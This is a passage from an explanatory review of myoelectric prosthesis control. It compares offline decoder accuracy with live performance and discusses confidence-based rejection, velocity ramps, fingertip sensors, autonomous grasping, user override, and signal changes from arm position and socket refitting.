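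An earlier experiment fits this explanation. In *The Influence of Training With Visual Biofeedback* (Nawfel, Englehart and Scheme, 2022), 12 able-bodied people trained a decoder in five ways on separate days. In two of them, participants steered a cursor to targets while the system recorded its training data. This gave significantly lower offline accuracy than prompted recordings, because the data included corrections and changes of effort, but control in the later test was generally no worse. Offline accuracy therefore depends on how consistent the recording is as well as on the decoder, and a researcher can raise it by asking participants for more uniform contractions.

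The explanation is plausible, but the 2026 experiment cannot establish it, mainly because the two groups of decoders also converted muscle effort into speed differently. The calibrated decoders used thresholds from the participant's own contractions, while the uncalibrated ones used thresholds from the whole training population. A few very strong people in that population raised the full-speed threshold to an average of 2.2 times the individual value. The same prompted contractions therefore produced half of full speed with individual thresholds but about a fifth with population thresholds. Hariri and colleagues gave the uncalibrated decoders a 20% boost, but this made up only part of the difference.

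The uncalibrated decoders also kept their advantage after a statistical adjustment for cursor speed. This rules out the explanation that they did better only because a slow cursor is easier to stop. But two cursors that enter a target at the same speed can still respond differently to a stray contraction. With population thresholds, a given change in effort changes the speed less, so a mislabelled twitch disturbs the cursor less. Separating the effect of the decoder from that of the thresholds would require running each decoder with both sets of thresholds. The five minutes of practice may also have helped the uncalibrated decoders a little, since all six used the same thresholds as the decoder in the practice session.

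Participants in the study used the calibrated decoders straight after calibration, before sweat or a shifted electrode could change the signal. This probably favoured calibration, which makes the lack of a benefit more striking. But no participant had a limb difference, and all wore the armband in the same orientation as the people in the training data. Hariri and colleagues expect that people with limb differences will need some individual adaptation. The result is therefore no reason to stop calibrating prostheses, but it is stronger evidence that a large gain in offline accuracy can disappear in use.

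The study also does not show whether offline accuracy would help in choosing between similar decoders. Five of the six uncalibrated decoders were within two percentage points of one another in offline accuracy. Across all six, the correlation between offline accuracy and completion rate was 0.54, but with so few decoders, that is compatible with a strong relationship or with none.

### The gap in earlier studies

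Accuracy already dropped sharply from recorded to live signals in early work with *BioPatRec*. Abbaspour and colleagues quote its 2013 averages as 92.1% offline and 67.4% in real time. In their own study, they tested nine classifiers on ten hand and wrist movements made by 15 able-bodied people. LDA, the best classifier offline, fell from 97.9% to 69.3% in real time. The paper's conclusion gives the gap between the best offline and best real-time results as around 14%, but the reported figures, 97.9% and 69.8%, are 28 percentage points apart.

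The gap between accuracy on recorded signals and accuracy in real time also appears with sensors other than EMG. In *Offline Versus Real-Time Grasp Prediction Employing a Wearable High-Density Lightmyography Armband*, Guan, Godoy and colleagues (2025) used light sensors on the forearm instead of electrodes. Their two types of decoder averaged 94% and 96% accuracy on recordings from ten people. When two of these people used the system live, accuracy was between 60% and 70%, and it fell below 35% after prolonged use.

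Part of the gap comes from lenient offline tests. Abbaspour and colleagues randomly split the windows from one recording between training and testing. Neighbouring windows shared 150 of their 200 milliseconds, so many test windows were nearly identical to windows the classifier had trained on. Hariri and colleagues avoided this by testing on a separate repetition, but they also used that repetition to decide when to stop training the calibrated decoders, which will have slightly inflated those decoders' measured accuracy.

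According to *Analyzing the impact of class transitions* (2022), researchers also often ignore the transitions between movements in both training and testing, which may be one reason offline accuracy poorly predicts performance in use. In a 2026 study, however, participants had the highest completion rate, 72.7%, with the decoder whose training data excluded the starts and ends of contractions. Prompts often mislabel those moments, so removing them may help more than keeping the transitions. The gain over ordinary training was again not significant after correction (p = 0.18).

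Abbaspour and colleagues' results also provide the best evidence that offline accuracy predicts performance in live use. Their nine classifiers ranged from 63% to 98% accuracy offline, and the more accurate ones generally had higher completion rates in live use (rank correlation about 0.87). The two least accurate offline had the lowest completion rates, 39% and 43%. However, one classifier with 84.8% offline accuracy had a completion rate of 47%, lower than the 55% achieved by another with 70.3% accuracy.

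This result is compatible with the near-zero correlation in the cursor experiment. Abbaspour and colleagues compared algorithms trained on the same recordings, whose accuracy varied widely, while Hariri and colleagues compared decoders trained on very different data. Offline accuracy can be used to detect an algorithm that fails to separate the gestures, but a score may also be higher because the training data closely resemble the test data.

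The live tests also differed. In the 2021 study, the participant made a movement on request, and the trial was complete once the classifier had made 20 correct decisions within ten seconds. At one decision every 50 milliseconds, a classifier that was right only one time in ten could pass. Wrong decisions delayed completion but did not have to be corrected, whereas in a cursor test they push the cursor off course, so this test comes much closer to measuring accuracy on live signals. The average completion times can also mislead, because Abbaspour and colleagues left out unfinished movements. The classifier with the lowest completion rate had the shortest average, 3.85 seconds, because only the easier movements remained.

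### How the calculation can hide errors

The way researchers calculate accuracy can also make a decoder look better than it is. *Offline Accuracy* (Ortiz Catalan, Rouhani and colleagues, 2015) examined measures that treat each movement as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a window of signal is "close" or not. With ten movements, the correct answer is usually "no", and decoders get nearly all of these easy cases right, which raises their scores.

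Suppose a recording has 1,000 windows, 100 for each of ten movements. The decoder recognises 50 of the 100 "close" windows and wrongly outputs "close" for 50 of the other 900. It classifies 50 + 850 windows correctly, an accuracy of 90% for this movement. Yet it misses half the intended "close" commands, and half the "close" commands it issues are wrong.

Ortiz Catalan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for each class, along with recall and precision, which expose such errors. Recall is the share of intended commands that the decoder recognises, and precision is the share of issued commands that the user intended. In this example both are 50%. Precision also differs between the two invented decoders in the opening section, although both were 95% accurate. When decoder A outputs "open", it is right 99% of the time, compared with 84% for decoder B.

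These measures are more informative about safety, but none of the offline measures that Ortiz Catalan and colleagues studied predicted how well the decoder worked in real time.

### Prosthesis users and physical tasks

*Translating Research on Myoelectric Control into Clinics* (Vujaklija, Roche and colleagues, 2017) compared offline accuracy with performance on physical tasks in seven men with forearm amputations. Each man wore a custom-made socket and a commercial hand with a powered wrist. To make the offline test realistic, the researchers recorded signals with the prosthesis on, in three arm positions and at three levels of force. They trained the classifier on signals from one position and tested it on signals from the other two. The men then did the Box and Block Test and the Southampton Hand Assessment Procedure (SHAP), a set of 26 mostly timed tasks on which a healthy hand scores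 about 100.

Two men had nearly the same SHAP score, just below 40, although one had an accuracy under 70% and the other over 85%. Two others had similar accuracies, between 70% and 75%, but SHAP scores of 27 and 47. Accuracy had even less to do with the number of blocks the men moved. On the three hand movements that matter most for this test, one man had an accuracy of 89% and moved 5 blocks, while another had an accuracy of 79% and moved 12.

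Seven people are too few to estimate a correlation well, and Vujaklija and colleagues present the data as an illustration. For the physical tasks, they also retrained the classifier on recordings from all three arm positions, so the offline figures belong to weaker versions of the decoders than the men used. This difference could have obscured a real relationship, but it cannot easily explain their most practical finding. Average accuracy was above 90% in the usual kind of offline test, without the prosthesis and in one arm position. Once the men put on the prosthesis, however, most could not finish the physical tests until the decoder had new training data.

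Tests with a cursor or a virtual arm might be a better guide to prosthesis use than offline accuracy. The best evidence comes from *Control within a virtual environment is correlated to functional outcomes* (2018), in which Hargrove, Miller and colleagues studied nine people with amputations above the elbow. All had undergone surgery that connects arm nerves to new muscles, and all used a powered elbow, wrist and hand or hook. In the Target Achievement Control test, they had 15 seconds to move a virtual arm into a given posture and hold it for two seconds, with each joint within 5 degrees of the target. They also completed five assessments with the physical prosthesis.

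| Physical assessment | Correlation with virtual completion time | Correlation with offline error |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.86 | −0.13 |
| Box and Block Test | −0.82 | −0.46 |
| Jebsen-Taylor hand function test (timed) | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Assessment of Capacity for Myoelectric Control | −0.85 | −0.31 |
| Clothespin task (timed) | 0.30 | 0.76 |

People who were quick with the virtual arm did well on four of the five assessments. Higher offline error went with worse performance in all the correlations, but only the correlation with the clothespin task was significant. With nine people, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

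The share of virtual postures that participants failed to reach did not correlate significantly with any physical assessment. By the time of this comparison, they failed only 3.7% of the time, which left little variation to compare. Completion rate is useful only if the task is hard enough. Hariri and colleagues chose targets so that people would miss many of them.

*A multifaceted suite of metrics for comparative myoelectric prosthesis controller research* points out that on-screen tests take no account of how the user moves the limb, or of how EMG changes when the arm changes position. These tests also don't involve a socket carrying the weight of a prosthesis. A false activation that moves the cursor off the target delays the user by only a second or so, while one that opens a prosthetic hand can end the task.

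### What recorded signals are good for

Recorded signals let researchers try many decoders on exactly the same data, which closed-loop tests cannot do because people contract their muscles differently as soon as they see what the decoder does. For this reason, Eddy and colleagues, in *A Framework and Call to Action*, consider offline measures useful for developing early models, but not a replacement for tests with a user. Before inviting any participants, Hariri and colleagues compared seven types of model on recordings from 280 people whose data had not been used to train them. Testing all seven on that many people in closed loop would have been impractical. The network they chose reached 79.3%, against 67.3% for LDA.

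Some offline measures may predict control better than accuracy does. *A Multi-Variate Approach to Predicting Myoelectric Control Usability* compared 32 of them. The best single predictor of throughput was feature efficiency, which concerns how well individual features separate the gestures. Average signal size, combined with how much a person's contractions vary when attempting the same gesture, predicted throughput much better. Variation plausibly matters because a person who varies a lot will often produce signals near the boundary with another gesture.

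Nawfel and colleagues extended the list to 33 measures in their 2022 experiment. Accuracy alone was a poor predictor of real-time control with every training method. The best combinations of three measures appeared to explain between 71% and 92% of the differences between people, depending on the outcome. These figures are almost certainly too high, because the experiment had only 12 participants, 33 measures allow 5,456 different sets of three, and the best set changed with the outcome and the training method. The figure for how often the cursor overshot was 92% with one training method and 5% with another. Nawfel and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be inflated. The consistency of a user's contractions looks like a promising measure to take at a fitting, but the formulas need testing on new people, including prosthesis users.

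### Is 90% accuracy enough?

Some papers treat a 10% error rate as the limit for a usable decoder. *Hierarchical strategy for sEMG classification of the hand/wrist gestures and forces*, a study of 15 people with forearm amputations, calls an offline error within 10% a positive result for a usable system, citing Scheme and Englehart. *Human-in-the-Loop Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Control of an Arm-Support Robot*, a 2025 study of stroke survivors, says the relationship between offline and online performance is not well understood, yet compares its error rates with the range "expected for a usable online controller". In 2005, Lock and colleagues wrote that there was no defined threshold of acceptability, however accurate the classifier.

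The later experiments give little support for an accuracy threshold. In the 2026 study, the decoder fine-tuned on five repetitions would pass a 90% threshold and all six uncalibrated decoders would fall far below it, but participants completed about as many targets with either kind. Two of the men Vujaklija and colleagues tested had accuracies above 95% but moved very different numbers of blocks. High accuracy and good control can occur together. In *A Novel Screen-Printed Textile Interface for High-Density Electromyography Recording*, one participant with an amputation had an offline accuracy of 96.9% and completed 93.3% of the online trials. The able-bodied participants also scored near the maximum on both measures, so their results cannot show where a threshold should lie.

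A single accuracy threshold would also be easier to meet in some tests than in others. Guan and colleagues got a live accuracy of around 80% when the decoder distinguished between five grasps and rest, compared with 60% to 70% for nine grasps and rest. A designer can therefore reach a target by offering fewer movements. Accuracy also depends on how much of the recording is rest. If a wearer keeps the hand still for 90% of the day, a decoder that always outputs "no movement" is 90% accurate even though it never moves the hand.

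A decoder that scores poorly on recorded signals can still match others in real-time control. In the cursor experiment, the decoder that adjusted itself to the user's signal level had an offline accuracy of 59.9%, the lowest of the nine. Its test recording began with three seconds of rest and then presented each gesture once, so its baseline for a normal signal came almost entirely from a relaxed arm. In continuous use it received a more varied signal, and participants completed 69.4% of their targets with it, slightly more than with any of the calibrated decoders.

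## What the hand should do when the decoder may be wrong

Participants in the cursor experiment missed more than a quarter of the targets even with the best of the nine decoders. A designer can try to improve the decoder, but can also change how the controller handles a doubtful decision. The controller can ignore the decision, carry it out slowly, or combine it with readings from sensors in the hand. Each option prevents some unintended movements but can also delay or alter movements the wearer wants.

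### Ignoring uncertain decisions

Rejection requires a confidence score, the decoder's estimate of the probability that its chosen movement is the right one. LDA provides this with little extra work, because its scores convert into probabilities:

confidence in k = exp(score(k)) / sum of exp(score(j)) over all movements j

Suppose "open" scores 12, "no movement" 10 and "close" 9. The exponentials of these scores are in the ratio 1 : 0.135 : 0.050, so the confidence in "open" is 1/1.185, or 84%. With a threshold of 80%, the hand opens. If "no movement" had scored 11, the confidence in "open" would have been 71%, and the controller would have discarded the decision and left the fingers where they were. The controller repeats the test for every window.

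*Effects of Confidence-Based Rejection on Usability and Error* (Robertson, Englehart and Scheme, 2019) describes a 2013 experiment in which Scheme, Hudgins and Englehart added confidence-based rejection to an LDA classifier. It improved real-time control for both able-bodied participants and people with amputations. The researchers heuristically found the best thresholds to be 0.97 for the able-bodied group and 0.90 for the group with amputations.

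Thresholds so close to 1 leave little room for adjustment. Robertson and colleagues therefore used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places each boundary to leave the widest margin between the examples of two movements. The SVM's correct decisions span a wider range of confidence than those of linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

Twenty-four able-bodied people, eight of them with some experience with muscle control, steered a cursor by opening and closing the hand and turning the wrist. They had ten seconds to reach each target and had to stay inside it for one second. Everyone first attempted 48 targets without rejection, then 48 at each of seven rejection thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80, in random order.

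Movement time, throughput and path efficiency were better at every threshold than without rejection, and throughput was best between 0.60 and 0.75. The cursor stopped significantly sooner only at thresholds of 0.70 and above. Completion rate did not differ significantly between any two settings, although the paper's discussion describes all the measures as significantly improved at any level of rejection. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the round without rejection always came first. It is less likely to explain the differences between thresholds, which were tested in random order.

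Robertson and colleagues also counted errors during the live task. They had no prompts to compare the decoder's decisions with, so they counted as an error any movement away from the target, and any movement after the participant had stopped inside it. Some were recognisable mistakes by the participant. For example, people sometimes tensed the opposing muscles to brake, as one might with a real limb, which made the cursor bounce backwards. The researchers attributed the remaining errors to misclassification or noise.

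Rejection reduced both kinds of error, but only the errors attributed to misclassification or noise correlated clearly with throughput (−0.39). The correlation for all errors was −0.18. Experienced participants made as many errors as novices but had higher throughput, perhaps because they could control the cursor at higher speeds. Even error counts from live use therefore do not fully measure how well someone can work with a decoder.

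### Why a strict threshold makes the hand sluggish

At a threshold of 0.80, many participants found that the controller responded sluggishly or did not start at all. Errors were still falling as the threshold rose, but the number of correct decisions the controller rejected was rising much faster.

This happens partly because confidence is low at the start of a contraction, when the window still contains mostly resting signal. Suppose the confidence in "close" rises through 0.35, 0.50, 0.62, 0.71, 0.77, 0.81 and 0.83 in decisions made 25 milliseconds apart. With a threshold of 0.60, the hand starts to close at the third decision. With 0.80 it starts at the sixth, 75 milliseconds later, and with 0.85 it never starts. The wearer may then contract harder, which can make the muscle signal look more like that of a different movement.

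Rejecting a decoder output mid-movement interrupts the movement and can make the hand stutter. Robertson and colleagues suggest that continuing the previous movement may sometimes work better than stopping. That would suit a wrist halfway through a turn, but it would make a hand closing on an egg keep squeezing.

A longer wait makes sense for machines that can do more damage. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a mobile robot that people with paralysed arms and legs control at home through muscle signals. The software treats low-confidence predictions as "Rest" and sends a command only when at least six of eleven predictions agree. This takes roughly 240 to 440 milliseconds, about two to four times the delay that Farrell and Weir recommended for a prosthetic hand. For one user, the researchers also reduced the number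 of right-hand gestures because the decoder recognised that hand's gestures less accurately. Removing a gesture amounts to rejecting it permanently, so the user loses that function.

### Working out the threshold

The right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the decision is correct, B the benefit of a correct movement and C the cost of a wrong one, and count doing nothing as zero. The average value of moving is then

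pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero when

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong movement does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the confidence threshold for moving is 0.8. If B is the benefit of a correct movement, moving at a confidence of 0.9 gains 0.5B on average, and moving at 0.7 loses 0.5B.

The formula treats doing nothing as harmless, which is reasonable for someone holding a cup, because the fingers keep their grip. But the man who could not let go of his banker's hand needed a movement, and staying still was the failure. To allow for such cases, let M be the cost of staying still when the user does want the movement. Doing nothing then has an average value of −pM, and the threshold becomes

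p > C / (B + C + M)

The invented costs below show how far the threshold for a single command, "open", can move.

| Situation | B | C | M | Threshold for "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty hand | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Holding a glass above a stone floor | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Fingers closed on a child's hand | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.10 |

How confident the controller must be before it opens the hand should depend on what the hand is holding. If the hand is empty, a mistaken "open" only wastes a moment, so the controller can act on weak evidence. It should require stronger evidence when the hand is holding a glass, because the same mistake could drop and break the glass. If the fingers have closed on a child's hand, the controller should open them even if the wearer probably intended something else. Lowering the threshold for "open" to 0.10 may not be enough to do this. If the controller considers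 only the most probable of five movements, that movement always has a probability of at least 0.20, so any threshold below 0.20 has no effect. The designer might therefore let the hand open even when another movement is more probable.

A controller could use a separate threshold for each command and change it with the state of the hand. Finger position and motor current can show that the fingers have closed on something, but they cannot distinguish a glass, which calls for a high threshold for "open", from a child's hand, which calls for a low one. Even with the glass, a high threshold makes it harder for the wearer to put it down. If the controller knows only that the hand is gripping something, any single threshold is a compromise between dropping things and failing to let go.

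### When confidence is misleading

The calculation works only if the confidence score is an accurate probability, meaning that about 80% of decisions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Statisticians call such scores well calibrated, which is different from the calibration in which a user records muscle contractions. Suppose only 60% of the decisions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and the harm from a wrong movement is four times the benefit B of a correct one. Moving then has an average value of 0.6B − 1.6B = −B, even though the confidence meets the threshold.

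The thresholds in the two rejection experiments suggest that LDA's confidence was too high. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the SVM's best thresholds of 0.60 to 0.75 would mean that a wrong movement hurt performance 1.5 to 3 times as much as a correct one helped it. That is believable for a cursor that has to go back over its path. LDA's threshold of 0.97 for able-bodied users would raise that ratio to 32, which is hard to believe for the same kind of task. More likely, many of LDA's wrong decisions had confidence scores above 0.9.

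LDA can also become more confident in a wrong movement as the user contracts harder. In the example from Patel and colleagues, trying harder to turn the wrist would have opened the hand. Near the boundary between the two movements, LDA would give them similar probabilities, and rejection could stop the hand. But the gap between two LDA scores changes linearly with the features, so the lead of "open" would keep growing as the contraction got stronger, and rejection would then let the wrong movement through. A lead of 3 over a single rival gives a confidence of 95%, and a lead of 6 gives 99.8%.

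Robertson and colleagues argue that rejection gives a decoder some tolerance of unfamiliar muscle patterns without extra training. This is plausible for patterns that fall between the known movements. But a pattern far from all the training examples can still lie deep inside one movement's region and get a high score. Detecting it requires a separate measure of how far the signal is from the training data.

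Unequal training weights, such as those Hariri and colleagues used, mean that the network's outputs are no longer plain probabilities. The weights already make false activations rarer, so adding a threshold of 0.8 would penalize those errors twice and make the hand less responsive than the designer intended.

A designer can check a decoder's confidence scores by grouping recorded decisions by score and counting how many in each group were correct. The recordings need to include the arm positions and loads of ordinary use. If the socket has shifted since calibration, the decoder's accuracy may fall while its confidence stays high.

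### Moving slowly at first

The threshold calculation treats all wrong decisions as equally harmful, although a brief error does much less harm than a long one. The controller can therefore begin a movement before the evidence for it is strong, as long as the movement begins slowly.

With the velocity ramp that Simon and colleagues tested in 2011, the controller reduces the speed of the new movement after every change in the classifier's decision, then lets it rise if the decision persists. The hand can still stop at once, because "no movement" has no speed to reduce.

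Suppose the fingers have a top speed of 100 millimetres per second, and a ramp raises their speed from 10% to 100% of the commanded speed over ten decisions, 25 milliseconds apart. One wrong decision then moves the fingers 0.25 millimetres, instead of 2.5 without the ramp. Eight wrong decisions in a row move them 9 millimetres instead of 20, which might still release a smooth cup but not a soft one. With a majority vote instead of the ramp, the same run of errors would still move the fingers at full speed.

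The ramp also slows correct movements. In this example, the fingers travel 13.75 millimetres in the first quarter of a second instead of 25, so they reach an object about 110 milliseconds late, although the wearer sees them start immediately. If every change of decision restarts the ramp, frequent errors slow the hand further. With one wrong decision in the opposite direction every half second, the hand would average 72% of full speed, compared with 90% without the ramp. A designer can reduce this loss by letting an interrupted movement resume near its previous speed.

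Simon and colleagues tested their ramp on people with and without amputations. In a virtual test, participants reached more of the target postures with the ramp and took more direct paths to them. They also used a physical prosthesis to stack one-inch cubes for three minutes. With the ramp, participants without amputations stacked 76% more cubes on average, and those with amputations stacked 89% more. The ramp also performed significantly better than majority voting, and 83% of participants preferred it.

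These are large gains, and they come from a physical task performed by participants who included people with amputations, whereas Robertson and colleagues tested only able-bodied people controlling a cursor. Stacking probably suits the ramp especially well, because a small twitch can knock over the stack. A task that mainly rewards speed, such as the Box and Block Test, might show less benefit.

Another practical advantage of a ramp over rejection is that it does not need a confidence score, so it slows wrong commands equally whether the decoder's confidence is high or low. However, it cannot prevent a long error. If a shifted electrode causes the decoder to output "open" for a full second, the ramp reaches full speed and the hand opens.

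### Sensors in the fingertips

Rejection and the ramp rely only on the decoder's output. Sensors in the hand can add information about the object, including how far away it is and how hard the fingers press on it. In December 2025, Marshall Trout and colleagues at the University of Utah published a test of a commercial hand that uses this information to help with the grasp.

The researchers gave the hand new fingertips with pressure and optical proximity sensors. According to the University of Utah's *U engineers give a bionic hand a mind of its own*, the fingertips could detect a cotton ball dropping on them. A neural network used the proximity readings to estimate the distance to the object, so each finger could move to a suitable position on its own. The controller continuously blended this position with the movement it decoded from the user's muscles.

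Nine people with intact limbs and four people with forearm amputations handled eggs, picked up paper and drank from a mug, among other tasks. Nature Asia's press release *Robotics* (2025) reports that they controlled grip force and finger position more precisely with a blend of their own signals and the automatic controller than with either alone. They also reported less mental effort and no increase in physical effort.

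The contrast was clearest when the four participants with amputations pretended to drink from a cup. Trout said in a report by Michigan Public (2025) that they could do this very reliably with help from the sensors, but without it they "crushed it or dropped it every single time". A difference that large is convincing even with four people, at least for this hand and this cup. But many wearers of conventional hands can manage a cup after years of practice, so this comparison does not show how much the sensors would help someone who already knows their hand well.

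The simplest way to blend the wearer's command with the automatic controller's is a weighted average, and the weights determine how much control the wearer keeps. Suppose a cup touches the fingers when the hand is 55% closed, and the controller aims for 60% to give a light grip. The wearer then commands a fully open hand, or 0%. With equal weights, the result is 30%, and the hand releases the cup. If the wearer's command has a weight of only 5%, the result is 57%, and the hand keeps holding the cup.

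The weighting has the same effect on a false "open". With equal weights, a decoder error can make the hand drop the cup, but with a weight of 5%, the hand hardly responds to the error. Proximity and pressure readings cannot show whether the wearer intended the command or the decoder made a mistake, so a hand that resists false commands will also resist some real ones. Trout and colleagues looked for a balance in which the user would not have to fight the machine for control. The right balance may differ between a person with reliable muscle signals and one whose socket often shifts.

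The sensors can also be wrong. A proximity sensor measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, which may be another object on the shelf or somebody's arm. Optical sensors depend on reflected light, so clear glass or a very dark surface could give a false distance. Designers have to test the hand with such objects as well as with ones it handles easily.

### Grasping without muscle signals

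Shi, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Biosignals-Free Autonomous Prosthetic Hand Control via Imitation Learning*, controlled the hand without muscle signals. The wearer moves the arm, and the controller opens and closes the hand automatically, using a wrist camera, fingertip force sensors and the positions of the finger joints.

The controller is a network trained by imitation to reproduce recorded human actions. One able-bodied person wore the prosthetic hand on the right arm and controlled its fingers by moving the left hand, which a camera tracked. This person grasped and released each of seven objects 20 times. The network learned to predict the next 20 finger positions from the current image and the last 30 readings of force and joint position. It closes the hand when an object is in a suitable place and opens it when the held object is close to the table.

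Nine other able-bodied people and one 61-year-old man with a limb difference tested the system, which had not been trained on data from any of them. They used the seven original objects and 18 new ones. A trial counted as a success only if the hand grasped the object, held it while the person lifted and lowered it, and released it. On average, 90% of trials succeeded, with rates of 92% for the original objects and 89% for the new ones. The network therefore worked well with unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar users, though only one of these users had a limb difference.

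The failures are more informative about safety than the average is. Shi and colleagues counted 238 failures and attributed ten to the user and the other 228 to the algorithm.

| What went wrong | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| The grip became unstable while the person lifted, held or lowered the object | 152 |
| The hand did not open to release the object | 52 |
| The hand closed too early, too loosely or otherwise failed to grasp | 23 |
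| The user lifted too soon or positioned the hand badly | 10 |
| The hand grasped the object again after releasing it | 1 |

The hand failed to open in about one of every 45 trials that reached the release stage. At that rate, someone who puts down 100 objects a day would experience the failure about twice a day. It is a nuisance at a laboratory table, but it could be dangerous if the hand were holding a hot pan or another person's fingers. The hand in these trials had no muscle input that the wearer could use to make it let go.

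Shi and colleagues suggest that grasping success could reach 100% if the user could pull back and try again. Retrying might fix many of the failed approaches to an object, but those are only a small part of the total. It does not help after a glass has fallen or while the hand will not release what it is holding.

Shi and colleagues also compare their grasping success rates of 95% to 99% for four objects with rates of 46% to 66% for muscle control in an earlier study, but the two studies defined success differently. The earlier study required the correct type of grip and two seconds of gentle shaking without a drop. Shi and colleagues counted a grasp as successful once the object moved upwards, and most of their failures happened after that point.

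The system also infers the wearer's intention from the scene, which can mislead it. If the wearer wants to drop a wrapper into a bin with no table in view, the hand might stay closed. If the wearer lowers a cup towards a table so that someone can fill it, the hand might open. The trials did not include such situations. Nearly all involved picking up an object and putting it back down, and in the handover test the participant received a bottle but did not have to pass one on.

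### How the wearer can overrule the hand

In the Utah design, the wearer's muscle signals are always part of the command, so the wearer doesn't have to switch out of an automatic mode. But the wearer can overrule the automatic grasp only if the decoder recognises "open" and the blend gives that command enough weight. Shi and colleagues plan to add an override that switches instantly to manual control. They also write that human intervention may not be essential for a fully autonomous hand, which is hard to reconcile with 52 failures to let go.

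If the wearer operates the override by contracting a muscle, the controller has to recognise that contraction, and it can make the same errors as any other decoder. A missed command leaves the wearer unable to override the hand, while a false activation switches off the automatic grip at the wrong moment. Requiring the contraction to last half a second would block most brief false activations, but would make every emergency release at least half a second late. A release button that bypasses the decoder avoids this problem, as long as the wearer has another hand free to press it.

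## Tests with the arm moved, the socket refitted or an electrode lost

A muscle command, unlike a release button, may not work the same way in every arm position. A person typically calibrates the decoder sitting down with the elbow bent, but later reaches for a high shelf, carries shopping, or takes the prosthesis off at night and puts it back on in the morning. The person still intends to close the hand, but the electrodes record a different signal.

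### Why the signals change

*Current Trends and Confounding Factors in Myoelectric Control* (Campbell, Phinyomark and Scheme, 2020) lists four main sources of variation: arm position, contraction strength, electrode shift, and changes within and between days.

*Real-time robustness evaluation of regression based myoelectric control against arm position change* (Hwang, Hahne and Müller, 2017) gives several reasons why arm position affects the signals that the electrodes record. Bending the elbow moves the muscles under the skin, so an electrode in the same place records from different muscle fibres. Muscles also contract to hold the arm up against gravity, and the socket presses differently on the electrodes. When the forearm is horizontal, the weight of the prosthesis tips the socket, which presses some electrodes into the skin and pulls others away from it. Anything heavy in the hand increases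 this effect.

Taking the prosthesis off and putting it back on shifts all the electrodes at once. *A Novel Percutaneous Electrode Implant for Improving Robustness in Advanced Myoelectric Control* attributes much of the loss of control over several days to this shift. Sweat changes the electrical contact with the skin. Fatigue typically makes the signal larger and slower for the same force, which raises the mean absolute value and lowers the number of zero crossings.

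An electrode that loses contact with the skin may also pick up hum from the mains supply. The hum can be much larger than the muscle signal, and at 50 hertz it crosses zero 20 times in a 200-millisecond window, whatever the muscle is doing. Unless a filter removes the hum, the decoder receives a signal that resembles a strong contraction under that electrode.

Biron (2017), in *Myoelectric pattern recognition state-based classification method for improved dynamic performance*, argues that calibrating with separate, steady contractions is not enough, because real use also involves changing from one movement to another. When a wearer goes directly from turning the wrist to opening the hand, the window briefly contains both patterns, and the decoder may assign the mixture to a third movement. Biron built a decoder that judges whether the contraction is steady or changing and applies different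 rules in each case. In a real-time test, participants completed significantly more tasks in less time with it than with standard LDA decoders. Hariri and colleagues saw a possible gain from leaving the starts and ends of contractions out of the training data. Biron's result does not contradict this, because the decoder had separate rules for transitions.

### A closed-loop test of arm position and refitting

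Hwang and colleagues tested the effects of arm position and refitting on live control. Their decoder used regression, which does not choose from a list of movements but calculates a continuous value for each direction of movement:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ + constant

Each x is the size of the signal at one electrode, and the weights w come from calibration. One weighted sum of these signals moved a cursor sideways when the participant bent the wrist, and another moved it up and down when the participant tilted the wrist towards the thumb or little finger.

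Thirteen able-bodied people and one man born without a right hand wore a stretchy sleeve with 16 electrodes. They calibrated in three arm positions. The researchers built four decoders for each person, one for each position and one from a mixture of all three, each using 96 seconds of data. Participants then tried every decoder in every position without knowing which one they had. Each of the 12 runs had 16 targets, and participants had ten seconds to reach each target and stay inside it for one second.

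The researchers then took the sleeve off, put it back on in roughly the same place and repeated all 12 runs without recalibrating. For the able-bodied participants, the electrodes had moved 1.16 centimetres on average, about a third of the distance between neighbouring electrodes.

On recorded signals, the decoders did significantly worse in arm positions not used for calibration, as earlier offline studies had found. But in live control before the refitting, able-bodied participants generally reached more than 90% of the targets in every position, and no measure of cursor control was significantly worse in a new position. Only muscle effort changed significantly, which suggests that people were adjusting their contractions to compensate. Hwang and colleagues warn that this extra effort could tire a wearer over time.

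Participants compensated less well for refitting. Control had been improving with practice but fell sharply in the first run after the refitting. It recovered partly in the second run, then stayed below its earlier level. One participant's path efficiency rose from 40% to 62% over the first two runs of the experiment, but was 41% and 46% in the first two runs after refitting. For the able-bodied group, all seven measures were significantly worse on average after refitting. Fatigue may have contributed, because the refitted runs always came last, but it does not explain a sudden drop followed by a partial recovery.

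People whose electrodes had moved further did not lose more control, but the shifts were too similar in size to show whether distance matters. The man with the limb difference was significantly worse on only two of the seven measures.

Hwang and colleagues also checked whether offline accuracy predicted live control after a change of arm position. Three of 42 correlations were significant, when about two would be expected by chance. The decoder calibrated in all three positions had no advantage in live control. From the recordings alone, a researcher would have concluded that arm position was a serious problem for these participants and that calibrating in all three positions solved it.

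### Why regression is easier to correct

Participants may have compensated so well partly because the decoder used regression. *User adaptation in Myoelectric Man-Machine Interfaces* (Hahne, Markovic and Farina, 2017) compared regression with an LDA classifier by adding electrical noise to one of eight electrode signals. Ten able-bodied people and one man with a forearm amputation tried to hold a cursor on a target while the noise either grew steadily or began suddenly. The noise affected both decoders about equally on recorded signals, but in live control it disturbed the cursor significantly less with regression.

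With regression, every change in the contraction changes the output. Suppose a shifted electrode gives only 70% of its earlier signal. A wearer who wants to close the hand at half speed gets 35% of full speed, sees that the fingers are slow, and contracts about 43% harder. A classifier gives less warning because its choice of movement stays the same while the signal drifts towards a boundary, then changes abruptly. The wearer can see that the hand is making the wrong movement, but not how to change the contraction.

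The researchers had told participants about the noise and asked them to work against it. Someone who is talking while holding a cup may not counter it as well. Regression also turns small disturbances into movement when the wearer wants the hand to stay still, so the controller needs thresholds below which the hand does not move.

### Tests with prosthesis users

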